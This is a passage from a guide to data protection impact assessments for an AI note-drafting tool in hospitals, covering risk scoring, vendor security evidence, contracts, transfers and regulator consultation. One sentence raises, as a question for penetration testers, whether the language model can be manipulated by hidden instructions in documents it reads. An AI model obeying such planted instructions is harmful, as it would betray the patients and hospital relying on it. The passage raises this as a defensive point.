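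Studies of AI harms give some support to the critics. For *Farsight* (2024), seven people rated the likelihood and severity of 895 possible harms from AI applications, with three raters for each harm. The raters' agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Raters only stated how strongly they agreed that a harm was likely or severe, so each could interpret those words differently.

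Even experts may disagree when they score risks. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI systems' responses about mental health. Their agreement on the likelihood and severity of harm was also close to chance, and they disagreed most about the most serious cases. The researchers attribute this to real differences between clinical approaches, which a better-worded scale might not remove.

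### The case for scoring anyway

People agree more when they answer specific questions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system for AI agents, eight people assessed threats after practising on two examples. They answered 21 narrower questions about each threat instead of choosing an overall severity, and the researchers calculated the severity band from their answers. The result matched the original assessor's band in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). The threats were technical and the bands were broad, so agreement would probably be lower for a harm such as a patient's embarrassment. Agreement also does not guarantee that a rating is correct.

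Even small differences in ratings can matter near a limit. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used written criteria to rate the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. In the hospital example, a difference of one level in likelihood is enough to raise the score for a false statement from 8 to 12, over the limit.

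There are still good reasons to use scores. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024), which proposes a system for scoring how responsibly organisations manage AI, calls subjectivity "a feature, not a bug", arguing that evaluators always have to use judgment and that guidelines help them express it in a structured way. Some of the professionals who told Zarrabi and colleagues that likelihood was guesswork also found simple scoring tables useful. In *Understanding practitioner perspectives on using privacy harm categories for privacy risk assessment*, 17 practitioners found privacy harms hard to quantify, but the study concludes that categories of harm make decisions about severity easier to justify.

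A score with reasons is also easier to challenge than a bare number or a general statement that the tool is safe. If the group writes "likelihood 2, because four of 200 signed notes contained a serious error", a doctor can object that the test used actors, and the DPO can ask about second-language speakers. Low scores do not protect a controller from penalties. According to Rijo, FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks low and still received a fine under Article 35.

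The hospital group could have a doctor and a security specialist score each risk separately and then explain any differences. If they still disagree by one level and the higher score is over the limit, the group should use the higher score. Similarly, the two assessors of security controls gave a control the weaker rating when the evidence was ambiguous.

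## Vendor evidence and the order of security review and DPIA

The hospital group estimated the chance of a mass leak at under 1% a year. To support that estimate, it has to know how well the vendor protects the recordings. It can find this out through a security review, in which an organisation checks whether a system and its vendor protect data against loss, alteration and unauthorised access.

A DPIA covers security too, but in it the group must also decide whether to record consultations at all and assess how recording affects patients. A tool can pass one review and fail the other. If the vendor encrypts the audio, controls access well and keeps every recording for 30 days, the security team may have no objection, even if the group has already found in its DPIA that it cannot justify the 30 days. A simple dictation program might be easy to justify but unsafe because the vendor's staff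 share one password.

Security teams also protect information that a DPIA doesn't cover, such as a hospital's building plans. The University of Manchester's *Information Governance Risk Review (IGRR)* therefore applies to any activity that involves processing or sharing data, even if none of it is personal.

### Where the reviews depend on each other

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to provide security appropriate to the risk to people. The security team therefore cannot finish its review until the group has worked out in the DPIA how badly a leak would harm patients. The DPIA team cannot finish either, because it needs the results of the security review to judge how likely a leak is.

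Suppose the security team finds that the vendor's American support staff can open recordings with just a password. The group might raise the likelihood of a mass leak from level 1 to level 3, which would increase the score from 5 to 15, above the group's limit of 10. The vendor then adds a second login step and restricts access to a few named employees. If the security team confirms that both changes work, the group can lower the score back to 5.

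The vendor contract also depends on both reviews. Under Article 28, a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance, and the security review provides much of the evidence for those guarantees. The contract must also describe the processing and bind the vendor to the controller's documented instructions. The group decides most of those instructions in the DPIA, including when the vendor deletes each kind of data.

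The EDPB template has several fields where the DPIA team can use the security team's work:

| Field in the template | What the security team can provide |
|---|---|
| Processors and sub-processors | A checked list of the companies that can reach the data |
| Supporting assets | The servers, connections and accounts that need protection |
| Relationships with processors, and international transfers | Evidence of the vendor's safeguards and of who has access from abroad |
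| Security measures | Whether encryption, backups and recovery after a failure work in practice |
| Threats from faults, misuse and attacks | Weaknesses such as excessive access rights or missing software updates |

The group does not need to copy a whole security report into these fields. The DPIA could give the main findings and refer to the full report, which fewer people could access. The EDPB suggests keeping very detailed inventories in separate technical documents and warns controllers not to publish sensitive security information.

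### What to ask the vendor for

A data-flow diagram is a good place to start. Manchester BRC's *BRC Information Governance (IG) tool kit* (2026), written for medical researchers, recommends one that names each organisation and its role, the data that moves between them and how it travels. The diagram should also show which data doesn't move. In the hospital's case, the audio might go to the vendor while the patient's file stays on the hospital's servers.

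The table lists the evidence the group needs and which review uses it.

| Evidence | Used in | What the group should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | Both | Every place that receives or stores audio, text or logs |
| List of subprocessors (the vendor's own suppliers) | Both | What each company does and which data it can read |
| Hosting and remote access | Both | Where the servers are, and from which countries staff can log in |
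| Retention and deletion | Both | The period for each kind of data, including backups and error reports |
| Use of inputs for training | Both | Whether the vendor reuses recordings, transcripts or doctors' corrections |
| Access controls and logs | Both | Who can open a recording, and whether the hospital can see that they did |
| Penetration test report | Mainly security | What the testers attacked, what they found and what the vendor has fixed |
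| ISO 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report | Mainly security | Which services and dates it covers |
| Model documentation | Both, but mainly the DPIA | Model versions, training data, known weaknesses and restrictions on use |
| Error rates for different groups of patients | DPIA | How the vendor tested the tool, and on whom |

The security and DPIA teams often need to ask different follow-up questions about items used in both reviews. If the vendor keeps transcripts for seven days, the security team will want to know who can read them during that time, while the DPIA team will want to know why doctors need them for seven days instead of two.

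Training on inputs matters for security because it copies the hospital's data into another system, which may have different users and weaker controls. It also affects the vendor's legal role. NHS England, which oversees the English health service, says in its guidance on note-drafting tools, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, that a supplier may become a joint controller if it determines some of the purposes and means of the processing. It wants organisations to make sure that the supplier does not use patient data for purposes beyond the person's care.

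The ICO mentions forms of model documentation such as model cards, which describe how a model performs under different conditions, and datasheets, which give the background of its training data. A product that combines several models may need more than one set. The EDPS gives the example of a voice translator that uses one model to transcribe speech, one to translate the text and one to speak the result. The note-drafting tool has at least two models, and a model card for the language model would not show the group how well the speech model handles accents.

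Some vendors cannot give full answers because they rent the model from another company. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for the managers who introduce such tools, warns that the "black-box nature" of third-party AI can make a privacy assessment difficult. It also lists many practical questions for buyers, such as whether the doctor has to start each recording by hand, whether the microphone is in a dedicated device or a smartphone, and whether the doctor controls what the tool writes into the patient's record. The answers could help both the security and DPIA teams, since a doctor's own phone is harder to secure and an automatic recording might catch a conversation that nobody meant to record.

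### What certificates and test reports leave open

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certificate means an outside auditor found that the company meets it. A SOC 2 report, which is more common among American vendors, contains an independent auditor's findings on a company's controls. British buyers often also ask for Cyber Essentials Plus. According to the Health Research Authority's *Summary of key national standards supporting digital and data assurance*, this scheme independently verifies that an organisation has key technical controls against common threats.

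| Document | What it supports | What the group still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 certificate | The vendor manages security systematically | Whether the certified scope includes this product and the teams that run it |
| SOC 2 report | Controls were suitable on one date (Type 1) or also worked over a period (Type 2) | Which failures the auditor found, whether the report covers subprocessors, and which controls the customer must provide |
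| Cyber Essentials Plus certificate | The vendor has basic protection against common attacks | Whether the AI service itself is secure |
| Penetration test report | Testers looked for weaknesses in a particular version | Whether they tested the AI features, and what has changed since |

The first gap in vendor evidence is often that it covers the company but not the product. The University of Glasgow's *Initial Supplier Assurance Document (Information Security)* asks suppliers about Cyber Essentials, ISO 27001 and their procedures for destroying data. It notes that these requirements are "not product or service specific", so a vendor could meet all of them and still sell a badly designed tool.

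Penetration tests examine the product more directly, but their scope varies. T-Pro, which sells a note-drafting tool called Scribe, says an accredited tester checks the tool's programming interfaces and infrastructure every year. A hospital would still need to ask whether the tester tried to manipulate the language model, for example with hidden instructions in a document that the tool reads.

The UK government's procurement note *PPN 014 Cyber essentials scheme* requires a supplier in scope to have a Cyber Essentials certificate or equivalent evidence when it is due to receive data, and to renew the certificate every year. A certificate that was valid when the vendor made its offer may have expired by launch, so the hospital group should check the dates again just before then.

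Official supplier lists do not replace these checks. NHS England has a registry of suppliers of note-drafting tools, with evidence that hospitals can use. But suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. The signatories of NHS England's *Cyber security charter for suppliers to the NHS* also describe their own security, without independent verification. Both lists can save a hospital time collecting documents, but the hospital still has to read them.

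However good the vendor's security evidence is, the hospital still has to answer the DPIA's questions about necessity and effects on patients. Vendors describe their own part in the DPIA in different ways. T-Pro says that DPIAs "have been completed for all clients", which a customer could mistake for a finished assessment of its own use. Accurx, which sells a similar tool, uses safer wording. It offers a partly completed form but tells customers that it cannot complete the DPIA for them.

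### Whether regulators prescribe an order

No supervisory authority appears to prescribe an order for the security review and the DPIA. The EDPB leaves the method to controllers. The ICO wants controllers to start the DPIA early and consult any processor. It lets them combine the DPIA with other assessments if the result contains everything a DPIA requires.

Under the GDPR, the controller must finish the DPIA before the processing starts, and it must have a contract with the vendor before the vendor handles any personal data for it. Within those limits, an organisation can start with the security review, start with the DPIA or do both at once. Published procedures from universities and health services include examples of each. Most are British, but the UK rules on DPIAs are nearly the same as the EU's.

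### Starting with the security review

The University of Oxford has a questionnaire in which suppliers describe their own security controls. In *Working with third parties*, the university's security team tells departments to plan this assessment before they select a supplier, since it can take many weeks. According to the university's *Third party security assessment*, departments can also use it for existing suppliers.

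This order works well when a buyer has several vendors to choose from. Suppose the hospital group has a shortlist of five. If two cannot show who has access to the recordings and a third has no recent penetration test, the group can reject all three before anyone describes their products in a DPIA.

The security team still needs some basic facts before it starts, including the kinds of data, the number of patients and the functions the hospital will use. Otherwise it may review the wrong system. For example, if the team reviewed the vendor's standard American service and the group then decided in the DPIA that it needed EU hosting, the security team would have to repeat part of the review for different servers and perhaps different subprocessors.

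A security approval can also mislead people. Managers who hear that the tool "passed" may tell doctors it is ready, which makes it harder for the DPIA team to recommend against recording. The group could avoid this by wording the approval precisely, for example, "The vendor's security is adequate for outpatient recordings if the hospital decides to make them."

A full security review is a reasonable first step for a tool that handles no personal data or is unlikely to need a DPIA. For the note-drafting tool, a short security check of the shortlist would be more useful, followed by a full review once the group has chosen a vendor.

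### Starting with the DPIA

Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber NHS Foundation Trust, a health service provider in the north of England, requires staff to complete the DPIA before they buy a system or sign a contract, "while you can still change your mind" (*Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) procedure*). The University of Bristol's *Outsourcing and third party compliance policy* requires only screening at the outset.

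Starting with the DPIA makes most sense when the purpose is doubtful. If a manager proposed using consultation recordings to rank doctors by how friendly they sound, the group could reject the idea without asking for a penetration test. This order also suits a system that the hospital builds itself, because the DPIA can influence the design before there is anything to test.

The main risk is that the DPIA team relies on the vendor's brochure to describe the product. It might write that all transcripts stay in the EU, and the security team might later find that the tool sends error reports containing pieces of transcript to a monitoring company in the United States. The DPIA team would then have to change the data-flow diagram, the list of recipients, the section on transfers and at least one risk score. If managers had already approved the DPIA, they would have to review it again.

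RDaSH avoids such early approval. Its DPO and information security staff must agree before the final DPIA can go through. Where software could harm patients by giving wrong information or omitting information, RDaSH also requires agreement on clinical safety. The DPIA therefore starts early but cannot finish until the other reviews have concluded.

The University of Oulu in Finland follows a similar order for AI services. Staff first describe the purpose, users and data, then carry out a preliminary data protection assessment if necessary, and then contact the ICT department. The university asks early on where the data is, whether it leaves the European Economic Area and whether the supplier trains models on it. Assessments are light, basic or extensive. A service gets the extensive assessment, which may include a DPIA, if it involves personal data, connects to other systems or includes an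 AI agent that can act by itself.

The advantage of Oulu's approach is that low-risk tools do not go through the whole process. But a short preliminary assessment can only be as accurate as the description of the tool it is based on, so the ICT department should be able to move the tool to a higher level when the department learns more.

### Running both from one intake form

One form can also start both reviews. The University of Manchester does this with an initial screening that covers data, IT systems and innovative technology, including AI. Depending on the answers, its information governance office may ask for a technical security assessment, a DPIA or both. Since June 2025 the office has started the screening itself, to reduce unnecessary or incorrect submissions.

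With a form like this, the hospital's project manager would not need to know which review a tool requires. The note-drafting tool would go to both teams, and the IT-request sorter would go only to the security team once screening showed that it did not need a DPIA.

For technical reviews of research projects, Manchester BRC adds that staff can arrange for outside partners to have access to the review software and answer questions directly. It does not expect project managers to be able to complete the technical form alone. The questions cover encryption, tests for weaknesses, login methods, activity logs, passwords and software updates, so a project manager who guessed the answers could easily mislead both teams.

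In NHS England's *Software Risk Management in GP Practices* (2025), family doctors' practices learn to start five tasks in parallel once they have a preferred product:

1. ask the supplier for its completed technology assessment form;
2. prepare the DPIA and the data processing agreement;
3. assess clinical safety;
4. have the local IT provider assess the software;
5. ask the regional health body for permission to install it.

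The form in the first task is the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), which also helps with all the other tasks. NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* describes separate sections on clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability (how well the product works with other systems), and usability and accessibility. NHS England suggests making the DPO accountable for the data protection section and the chief information security officer or chief technology officer for technical security, so each specialist reads the part they understand and the supplier completes the form only once.

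NHS England shortened the form by 25% in February 2026 and removed questions that suppliers already answer elsewhere. It tells hospitals not to write their own versions, because these cause further delays. Hospitals can still send additional questions on matters the form does not cover. They may need to for note-drafting tools, which NHS England cites as an example of products that can be subject to extra standards.

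The security and compliance teams can work in parallel using separate forms. The University of Greenwich's *Procedure for Information Security Checklists and Privacy Impact Assessments* (2025) has project leads send one form to the compliance team and another to the security team at the start of a project, in no set order. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Projects control procedure* has project managers complete a security assessment and a DPIA before a project begins. However, a vendor may describe its storage differently in each form, and nobody will notice unless the teams compare them.

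The practice also exists outside countries with the GDPR or a version of it. In Canada, the University of Waterloo's *Approval & Support* describes a single request that starts both an information risk assessment and a privacy assessment of an AI tool.

If the security review and DPIA run in parallel, both teams may spend time on an idea that the group should have rejected at once, or they may assess different versions of the product. A short joint meeting at the start would reduce the first risk. To reduce the second, the group could keep all the vendor's evidence in one folder and have one person record every change to the product or its settings.

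These procedures show what organisations tell their staff to do, but they contain no comparison of the results. The main argument for working in parallel is therefore that each team needs information from the other, which is a strong argument for a high-risk AI tool that the hospital seriously intends to buy. A small organisation in which one person does both reviews would gain less, though it could still ask the vendor all its questions at once.

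### Assessing transfers outside the EU

The hospital group has an extra step because the vendor hosts the tool partly in the United States. Chapter V of the GDPR allows transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area only under certain conditions. Remote access from the United States can count as a transfer even when the servers are in Europe.

The simplest basis is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country or a group of organisations protects data well enough. The Commission adopted one in 2023 for American companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The group would have to check that each American company receiving the data is on the framework's list and that its listing covers this kind of data. It should also check that the decision is still in force, since the EU's Court of Justice struck down the framework's two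 predecessors in 2015 and 2020.

If no adequacy decision applies, the group and the vendor can usually rely on standard contractual clauses, which are model terms approved by the Commission. They must then assess whether the law and practice of the other country would prevent the recipient from complying with the clauses. For the note-drafting tool, this transfer assessment would include whether public authorities could demand the recordings and whether patients could challenge such a demand in court.

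Both reviews contribute to the transfer assessment. The DPIA team knows how sensitive the recordings are, and the security team can find out who holds the encryption keys. Encryption would protect stored audio if the hospital alone held the key. It would help much less while the tool is working, because the speech model has to process unencrypted audio. If the remaining protection is not good enough, the group must avoid the transfer, for example by keeping hosting and support entirely within the EU.

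The group can start this assessment as soon as it has the list of subprocessors and their locations. It should finish before signing the contract, because the result may determine which service it buys. In the EDPB template, the controller records the legal mechanism for the transfer with the data flows and discusses the safeguards in the section on compliance measures. A transfer with a valid mechanism can still be unnecessary.

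### When to negotiate and sign the contract

Vendors and health services sometimes differ on when a customer should accept the data processing agreement. Davies's *Accurx Scribe* lists accepting the company's agreement as the first item on a checklist for customers. In NHS England's guide for family doctors, a practice reviews and signs the DPIA, checks that the agreement reflects it, and then signs the agreement.

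The law lets a customer sign the contract before or after completing the DPIA, as long as both are in place before the vendor receives patient data. But a customer that signs first may find out during the DPIA that it needs shorter retention or a different subprocessor, and by then the vendor has less reason to agree. For note-drafting tools, NHS England tells organisations not to enter commercial agreements until the supplier meets all national and local requirements.

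Negotiation should start much earlier than the signature. The hospital group can send its essential terms together with its request for evidence:

- no training on recordings, transcripts or corrections;
- deletion of each kind of data within the period the group has planned;
- advance notice of new subprocessors and new model versions;
- access to a summary of each year's penetration test;
- help with patients' requests and with later updates to the DPIA.

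If a vendor rejects the first term, the group learns this important fact before either team has done much work. Accepting every term is only a promise, so the security team should check the settings where it can. If the vendor wants to protect its test reports, the two sides can sign a confidentiality agreement first, which does not commit the hospital to buying anything.

NHS England has published a template agreement for these tools, *AI enabled ambient scribing products template DSPA*, and a matching assessment form, *AI enabled ambient scribing products template DPIA*. Using both could make it easier to keep the instructions in the contract consistent with the DPIA. NHS England also recommends that family doctors include a right to leave the contract after six months without penalty, which would be useful if the tool worked less well with real patients than in tests.

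These requirements still apply during a trial. NHS England limits pilots of note-drafting tools to four months and does not allow organisations to use a pilot to avoid compliance. In its guide for family doctors, NHS England applies the same checklist to free products and warns that a practice may be giving access to patient data in exchange for them.

### A recommended order for the hospital group

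The hospital group should use one intake form and run the two reviews in parallel, with a short joint check first. The steps could be:

1. **Intake.** The department that wants the tool describes the purpose, the patients, the data and the functions it will use. The DPO and the head of security read the form together and reject the proposal if it has an obvious, serious problem.
2. **Evidence.** One person sends the vendor a single list of questions and the essential contract terms. Both teams keep the replies in the same folder.
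3. **Data flow.** The teams agree on one diagram and confirm it with the vendor.
4. **Parallel work.** The security team examines the system while the DPIA team works on purpose, necessity and effects on patients. Other specialists begin the transfer assessment and any clinical safety review.
5. **Exchange of results.** The security team explains how likely each failure is. The DPIA team explains how serious it would be and which settings it wants to change.
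6. **Changes.** The vendor adjusts the product, the lawyers adjust the contract, and each team checks only the parts that these changes affect.
7. **Decision and signature.** The DPO and management consider the completed DPIA. If they approve it, the group signs the contract.
8. **Final check.** The security team confirms that the live settings match the approved ones before the first patient's consultation.

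Suppose that in step 4 the security team finds pieces of transcript in error reports that the vendor keeps for 90 days. The DPIA team had written that the vendor deletes transcripts after seven days. Because nobody has approved the DPIA or signed the contract yet, the group can ask the vendor to remove the text from the reports, add that requirement to the contract and correct the diagram. Only the error reports need another security check.

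As a simple final check, two employees can record a mock consultation and one of them can sign the note. The security team then asks the vendor to show that the audio has been deleted. A week later, the team looks for the transcript, including in the error reports. If either the audio or the transcript is still there, the launch has to wait.

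## Consultation, approval and referral to the regulator

The hospital group now has a finished draft, and evidence from the vendor and the security team supports its scores. Management cannot decide on the draft until the DPO has advised on it.

### The DPO's advice

The DPO gives the advice that Article 35(2) requires and, under Article 39, monitors how the controller carries out the assessment. A DPO who wrote the whole DPIA and then approved it would be checking their own work, and Article 38(6) forbids giving a DPO tasks that create a conflict of interest. The law leaves the decision to the controller, but some organisations, such as the English health trust RDaSH, give the DPO a veto.

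The EDPB's template has a space for the DPO's opinion and recommendations, where the controller also explains how it has followed them. The template has no separate space for rejected advice, which a regulator would probably most want to read about, so the controller should give its reasons for rejecting any advice in the same place.

Suppose the DPO recommends deleting transcripts after three days instead of seven. The number of transcripts a thief could steal would fall from about 30,000 to at most 18,000. The medical director objects that part-time doctors often correct a note five or six days later. Management could keep the seven days for the first two months, count how many transcripts doctors open after the third day, and then decide. The DPO might still disagree, but a later reader could see the advice and why management did not follow it.

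### Asking patients and staff

The GDPR does not specify when it is "appropriate" to seek data subjects' views under Article 35(9). The controller does not have to seek them at the expense of commercial or public interests or the security of the processing.

The Article 29 Working Party accepts various methods of consulting the people whose data will be processed, such as a survey or a question to staff representatives. A controller that does not consult them should record why, for example because doing so would reveal confidential business plans or be impracticable. It should also record any decision that goes against the views it receives. A patient's consent to a recording does not count as consultation, because the patient is agreeing to a plan that is already settled.

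The hospital group would struggle to justify not consulting patients, since it meets them every day and has no confidential plans to protect. It could show a plain description of the tool to its patient council and to ten patients who speak the local language as a second language. If several said they would find it hard to refuse with the doctor waiting and the microphone on the desk, the group could put the question in the appointment letter so that patients can refuse in advance. Even a consultation too small to represent all patients can identify problems that the project team has missed.

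Staff may have stronger rights than patients, depending on national law. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technical equipment to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this rule to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The note-drafting tool logs which doctor used it and when, so the rule would probably apply even though the group has barred managers from using the logs to judge doctors. If the employer and the works council cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Public hospitals in Germany have staff councils instead, under separate laws. In the Netherlands, a works council must consent to rules on handling staff data and to systems suitable for monitoring staff, and an employer that fails to get consent can ask a court for permission.

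A hospital in either country could therefore finish its DPIA and still be unable to launch the system. It would do better to show the draft to the staff representatives early and agree with them on who can read the logs. Their agreement would not replace the patients' views.

### The four possible decisions

The template ends with a choice of four outcomes:

| Outcome | When it applies | Hospital example |
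|---|---|---|
| Rejected | The controller must abandon the processing | The vendor insists on training its models on the recordings |
| Consultation | Residual risk is still high and the controller does not want to give up, or national law requires it to consult | Wrong doses remain common in some patients' notes despite every available safeguard |
| Approved | Residual risk is acceptable and national law does not require consultation | All the safeguards already work in the live system |
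| Conditionally approved | The processing may start only after the controller has met listed conditions | The vendor must first remove pieces of transcript from its error reports |

Conditional approval is often the most accurate choice for an AI tool, because the residual scores depend on safeguards not yet in place. For example, the hospital group's score for second-language speakers stays at 12, over the limit, until doctors start reading drug names and doses back to them.

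A condition should be specific enough to check. "Improve accuracy for second-language speakers" is too vague. A better version is "In a test of 200 consultations with second-language speakers, no more than six signed notes contain a serious error", which matches the 3% limit for level 2 on the group's scale. The template has numbered lines for the conditions but no column for who confirms them, so the group should add names. It should also fill in the reasons for the decision, even though the EDPB treats them as optional.

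The controller also records on the form the date a responsible official approved the DPIA as complete. Approving the DPIA does not mean approving the tool, because a thorough DPIA can end in the tool's rejection. The official needs the authority to stop the project, so the manager in charge of delivering it would be a poor choice.

The controller also states whether it will publish the DPIA. The GDPR does not require publication, but the working party encourages controllers to consider publishing at least a summary. A hospital could give that summary to patients who ask about the microphone.

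### When the controller must consult the authority

Article 36(1), reproduced in Convert's *Article 36 GDPR Prior consultation*, requires the controller to consult the regulator if the DPIA indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". Read literally, this could cover almost every DPIA, since most processing that needs one would be high-risk without safeguards. Recital 94 describes a narrower case, in which the controller believes it cannot reduce the risk by reasonable means, given the available technology and the cost. The working party and the EDPB likewise require consultation only when residual risk is high.

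The working party gives examples where people could suffer serious or irreversible consequences, such as a threat to their life or the loss of their job, and others where the harm is clearly going to happen, for instance because the controller has not fixed a well-known security flaw.

*Article 36 prior consultation*, a guide to the provision, explains that a member state may also require controllers to consult the authority and obtain its permission for tasks in the public interest. The GDPR expressly includes public health and social protection among these tasks. A public hospital therefore has to check its national law even if all its residual risks are low.

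The controller must send the authority:

- the responsibilities of the controller, any joint controllers and the processors, where relevant;
- the purposes and means of the processing;
- the safeguards;
- the DPO's contact details, if there is a DPO;
- the DPIA itself;
- anything else the authority requests.

If the authority thinks the plan would break the GDPR, it has up to eight weeks from receiving the request to give written advice. It can add six weeks for complex processing, but must announce the extension and give its reasons within one month of receiving the request. It can also suspend these periods while it waits for information it has asked for. Suppose the hospital group's request arrives on 1 March 2027:

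| Situation | Latest date for the advice |
|---|---|
| No extension | 26 April 2027 |
| Extension, announced by 1 April | 7 June 2027 |
| Extension, and the group takes three weeks to answer a question | 28 June 2027 |

The suspension has no maximum length. If the authority asked how the speech model handles accents and the vendor took two months to reply, the decision could be delayed by two months. The group can reduce this risk by collecting the vendor's evidence before it sends the consultation request.

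The authority does not have to give advice if it finds nothing wrong, so it may not reply. The lack of a reply does not count as approval, because Recital 94 preserves the authority's power to intervene later, including by prohibiting the processing.

During a consultation, the authority can use any of its powers under Article 58. It can demand documents, warn that the plan is likely to break the law, order changes, impose a temporary or permanent ban, or stop data transfers to another country. A warning can be enough to stop a project. In a case that did not involve AI, the Dutch authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) formally warned the country's National Archives in November 2024 about a plan to publish files on some 485,000 suspected wartime collaborators online. According to the authority's annual report, the publication could not go ahead as planned.

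### How often controllers use it

Prior consultation seems to be rare in most countries. Osiej and Czarnecki (2020), in *The requests for prior consultation*, collected figures from the authorities that answered their questions, covering roughly the first two and a half years of the GDPR:

| Country | Requests | Fines imposed by the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 5 |
| Croatia | 35 | Not given |
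| Sweden | 30 | Not given |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 3 |
| Iceland | 5 | 2 |
| Latvia | 5 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 26 |

In Poland, the authority had never given advice under the prior consultation procedure. The first request, in October 2018, failed because the power of attorney was wrong and some required information was missing. A few other letters were titled "request for prior consultation" but contained ordinary legal questions.

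Osiej and Czarnecki suggest that organisations avoid the procedure because they fear fines, noting that Finland had many requests and few fines, while Germany had the reverse. They admit that they have too little data to prove a connection. The UK does not fit the pattern well, since it had only three fines but also few requests. Relative to population, Finland had about 16 requests per million people and Iceland about 14, against fewer than one per million in the UK. The figures combine requests caused by high residual risk with those that national law required, and they predate the spread of generative AI.

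The design of the procedure offers a simpler explanation. A controller has to consult the regulator only if it cannot lower the risk and still wants to go ahead. Most controllers can add a safeguard or drop the riskiest feature, as the hospital group did when it excluded psychiatric consultations. A controller can also avoid consultation by scoring its risks low, since nobody outside the organisation normally sees the scores. If it does request consultation, it has to tell the regulator in writing that its plan is still high-risk, and the regulator can ban the plan. Osiej and Czarnecki also mention poor risk analysis as a cause, because a controller that overlooks a high risk will not report it.

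A controller that consults the authority, describes its plan honestly and follows the advice would be in a much better position than one that asked nobody. But the claim that consulting practically eliminates the risk of the authority objecting later goes too far, given Recital 94.

The authority can also give negative advice, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did in 2024 at the end of a prior consultation on FaceF1nder, a face-recognition system for the Dutch police. Police work usually falls under separate data protection rules with their own consultation procedure, so this was probably not an Article 36 case.

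### Talking to the regulator voluntarily

An organisation can also approach the authority when the residual risk is not high. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) does a lot of this work because it is the lead supervisory authority for the many large technology companies with European headquarters in Ireland. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls this engagement a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox" in which the DPC can influence a product's design before any processing starts.

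| | Prior consultation | Voluntary engagement |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | High residual risk, or national law | Either side makes contact |
| Time limit | Eight weeks, or 14 with an extension, plus suspensions | None in the GDPR |
| Usual result | Written advice if the plan would break the law | Recommendations |
| Does it approve the product? | No | No |

Calling these engagements "voluntary" needs some qualification. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 352 engagements directly concerning technology companies in 2025. The DPC made the first contact in 200 of them, and the companies in 152. A company contacted by the DPC may feel free to reject a recommendation, but it knows that the DPC can open an inquiry.

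The service is not only for large companies. Of the DPC's 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, 123 were in the health sector. But access depends on the country. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported that it lacked the resources to answer many of the requests for meetings and guidance it received in 2024.

In a case similar to the hospital group's, Sweden's data protection authority worked with the municipality of Kalmar on AI transcription for social workers and published the results on 13 April 2026. According to PAI Platform's *Sweden's IMY Issues Innovation-Sandbox Guidance on AI Transcription in Social Services* (2026), the authority concluded that the GDPR allows such transcription if people always review the output and the municipality takes specific technical and organisational measures. The hospital group could cite this conclusion to support its rule that doctors check every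 draft, but not as permission, because the case concerned social services and the Swedish authority does not speak for other countries' regulators.

An informal conversation with the regulator does not replace prior consultation. If the residual risk is high, the group still has to send a formal request.

### What Ireland's regulator found

On 25 September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) published a review of its AI supervision between 2021 and 2025. In that period it supervised about 180 AI products and services from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok (Data Protection Commission, 2026). They ranged from language models and agents to face recognition and age checks.

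The amount of AI work at Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) grew sharply, partly because of generative AI. Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, cites figures from Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner at the DPC, who spoke at a conference in May. AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's engagement with controllers. Products related to generative AI made up 79% of that AI work, or about a fifth of all engagement with controllers.

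Transparency was the most prominent problem. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that it came up in 72% of the supervision team's "decisions", but the DPC's own charts show recommendations, which are less formal and do not establish that a company broke the law. The other main concern was how companies rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for training AI. The DPC also reports improvements in data minimisation (using no more data than necessary) and in the protection of children.

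Several faults concerned the notices that tell people how a company uses their data. Some notices were hard to find. Others did not address the people who used the product, or described features those people did not use. Some controllers withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as fear that fraudsters would evade a detection system if they knew about it. The DPC replied that explaining the processing afterwards does not satisfy the duty to explain it beforehand.

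A separate check of Irish supermarkets and convenience stores found a similar problem with internal documents. According to the DPC's annual report, one retailer sent it a record of processing that was based on a British template and did not properly describe what the company did in Ireland. The hospital group could make the same mistake by copying the vendor's model DPIA or a notice written for another hospital. Its patients need to know that the tool records their consultation, who receives the audio and how to refuse.

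Most of the DPC's AI engagements ended in recommendations. In the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’*, Dale Sunderland, one of the DPC's three commissioners, says companies have mostly accepted them and the aim is to find "red lines" before a product reaches the market. The DPC concludes that approaching the regulator early is the most effective route to responsible innovation. However, it is judging its own method, and it does not compare these products with others that launched without such contact. The individual cases are better evidence because they show what changed.

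### Google Bard in 2023

Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and the United Kingdom in March 2023 and extended it to about 180 countries and territories in May, leaving out the EU. In June the DPC said Google had only recently told it of plans to launch Bard in the EU that week. The DPC had not received a detailed briefing or seen a DPIA, and it asked for both urgently. On 13 June it said the launch would not happen that week.

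Google, however, said it had announced in May that it would bring Bard to the EU responsibly, after talking to experts and regulators, and that these talks were part of that process.

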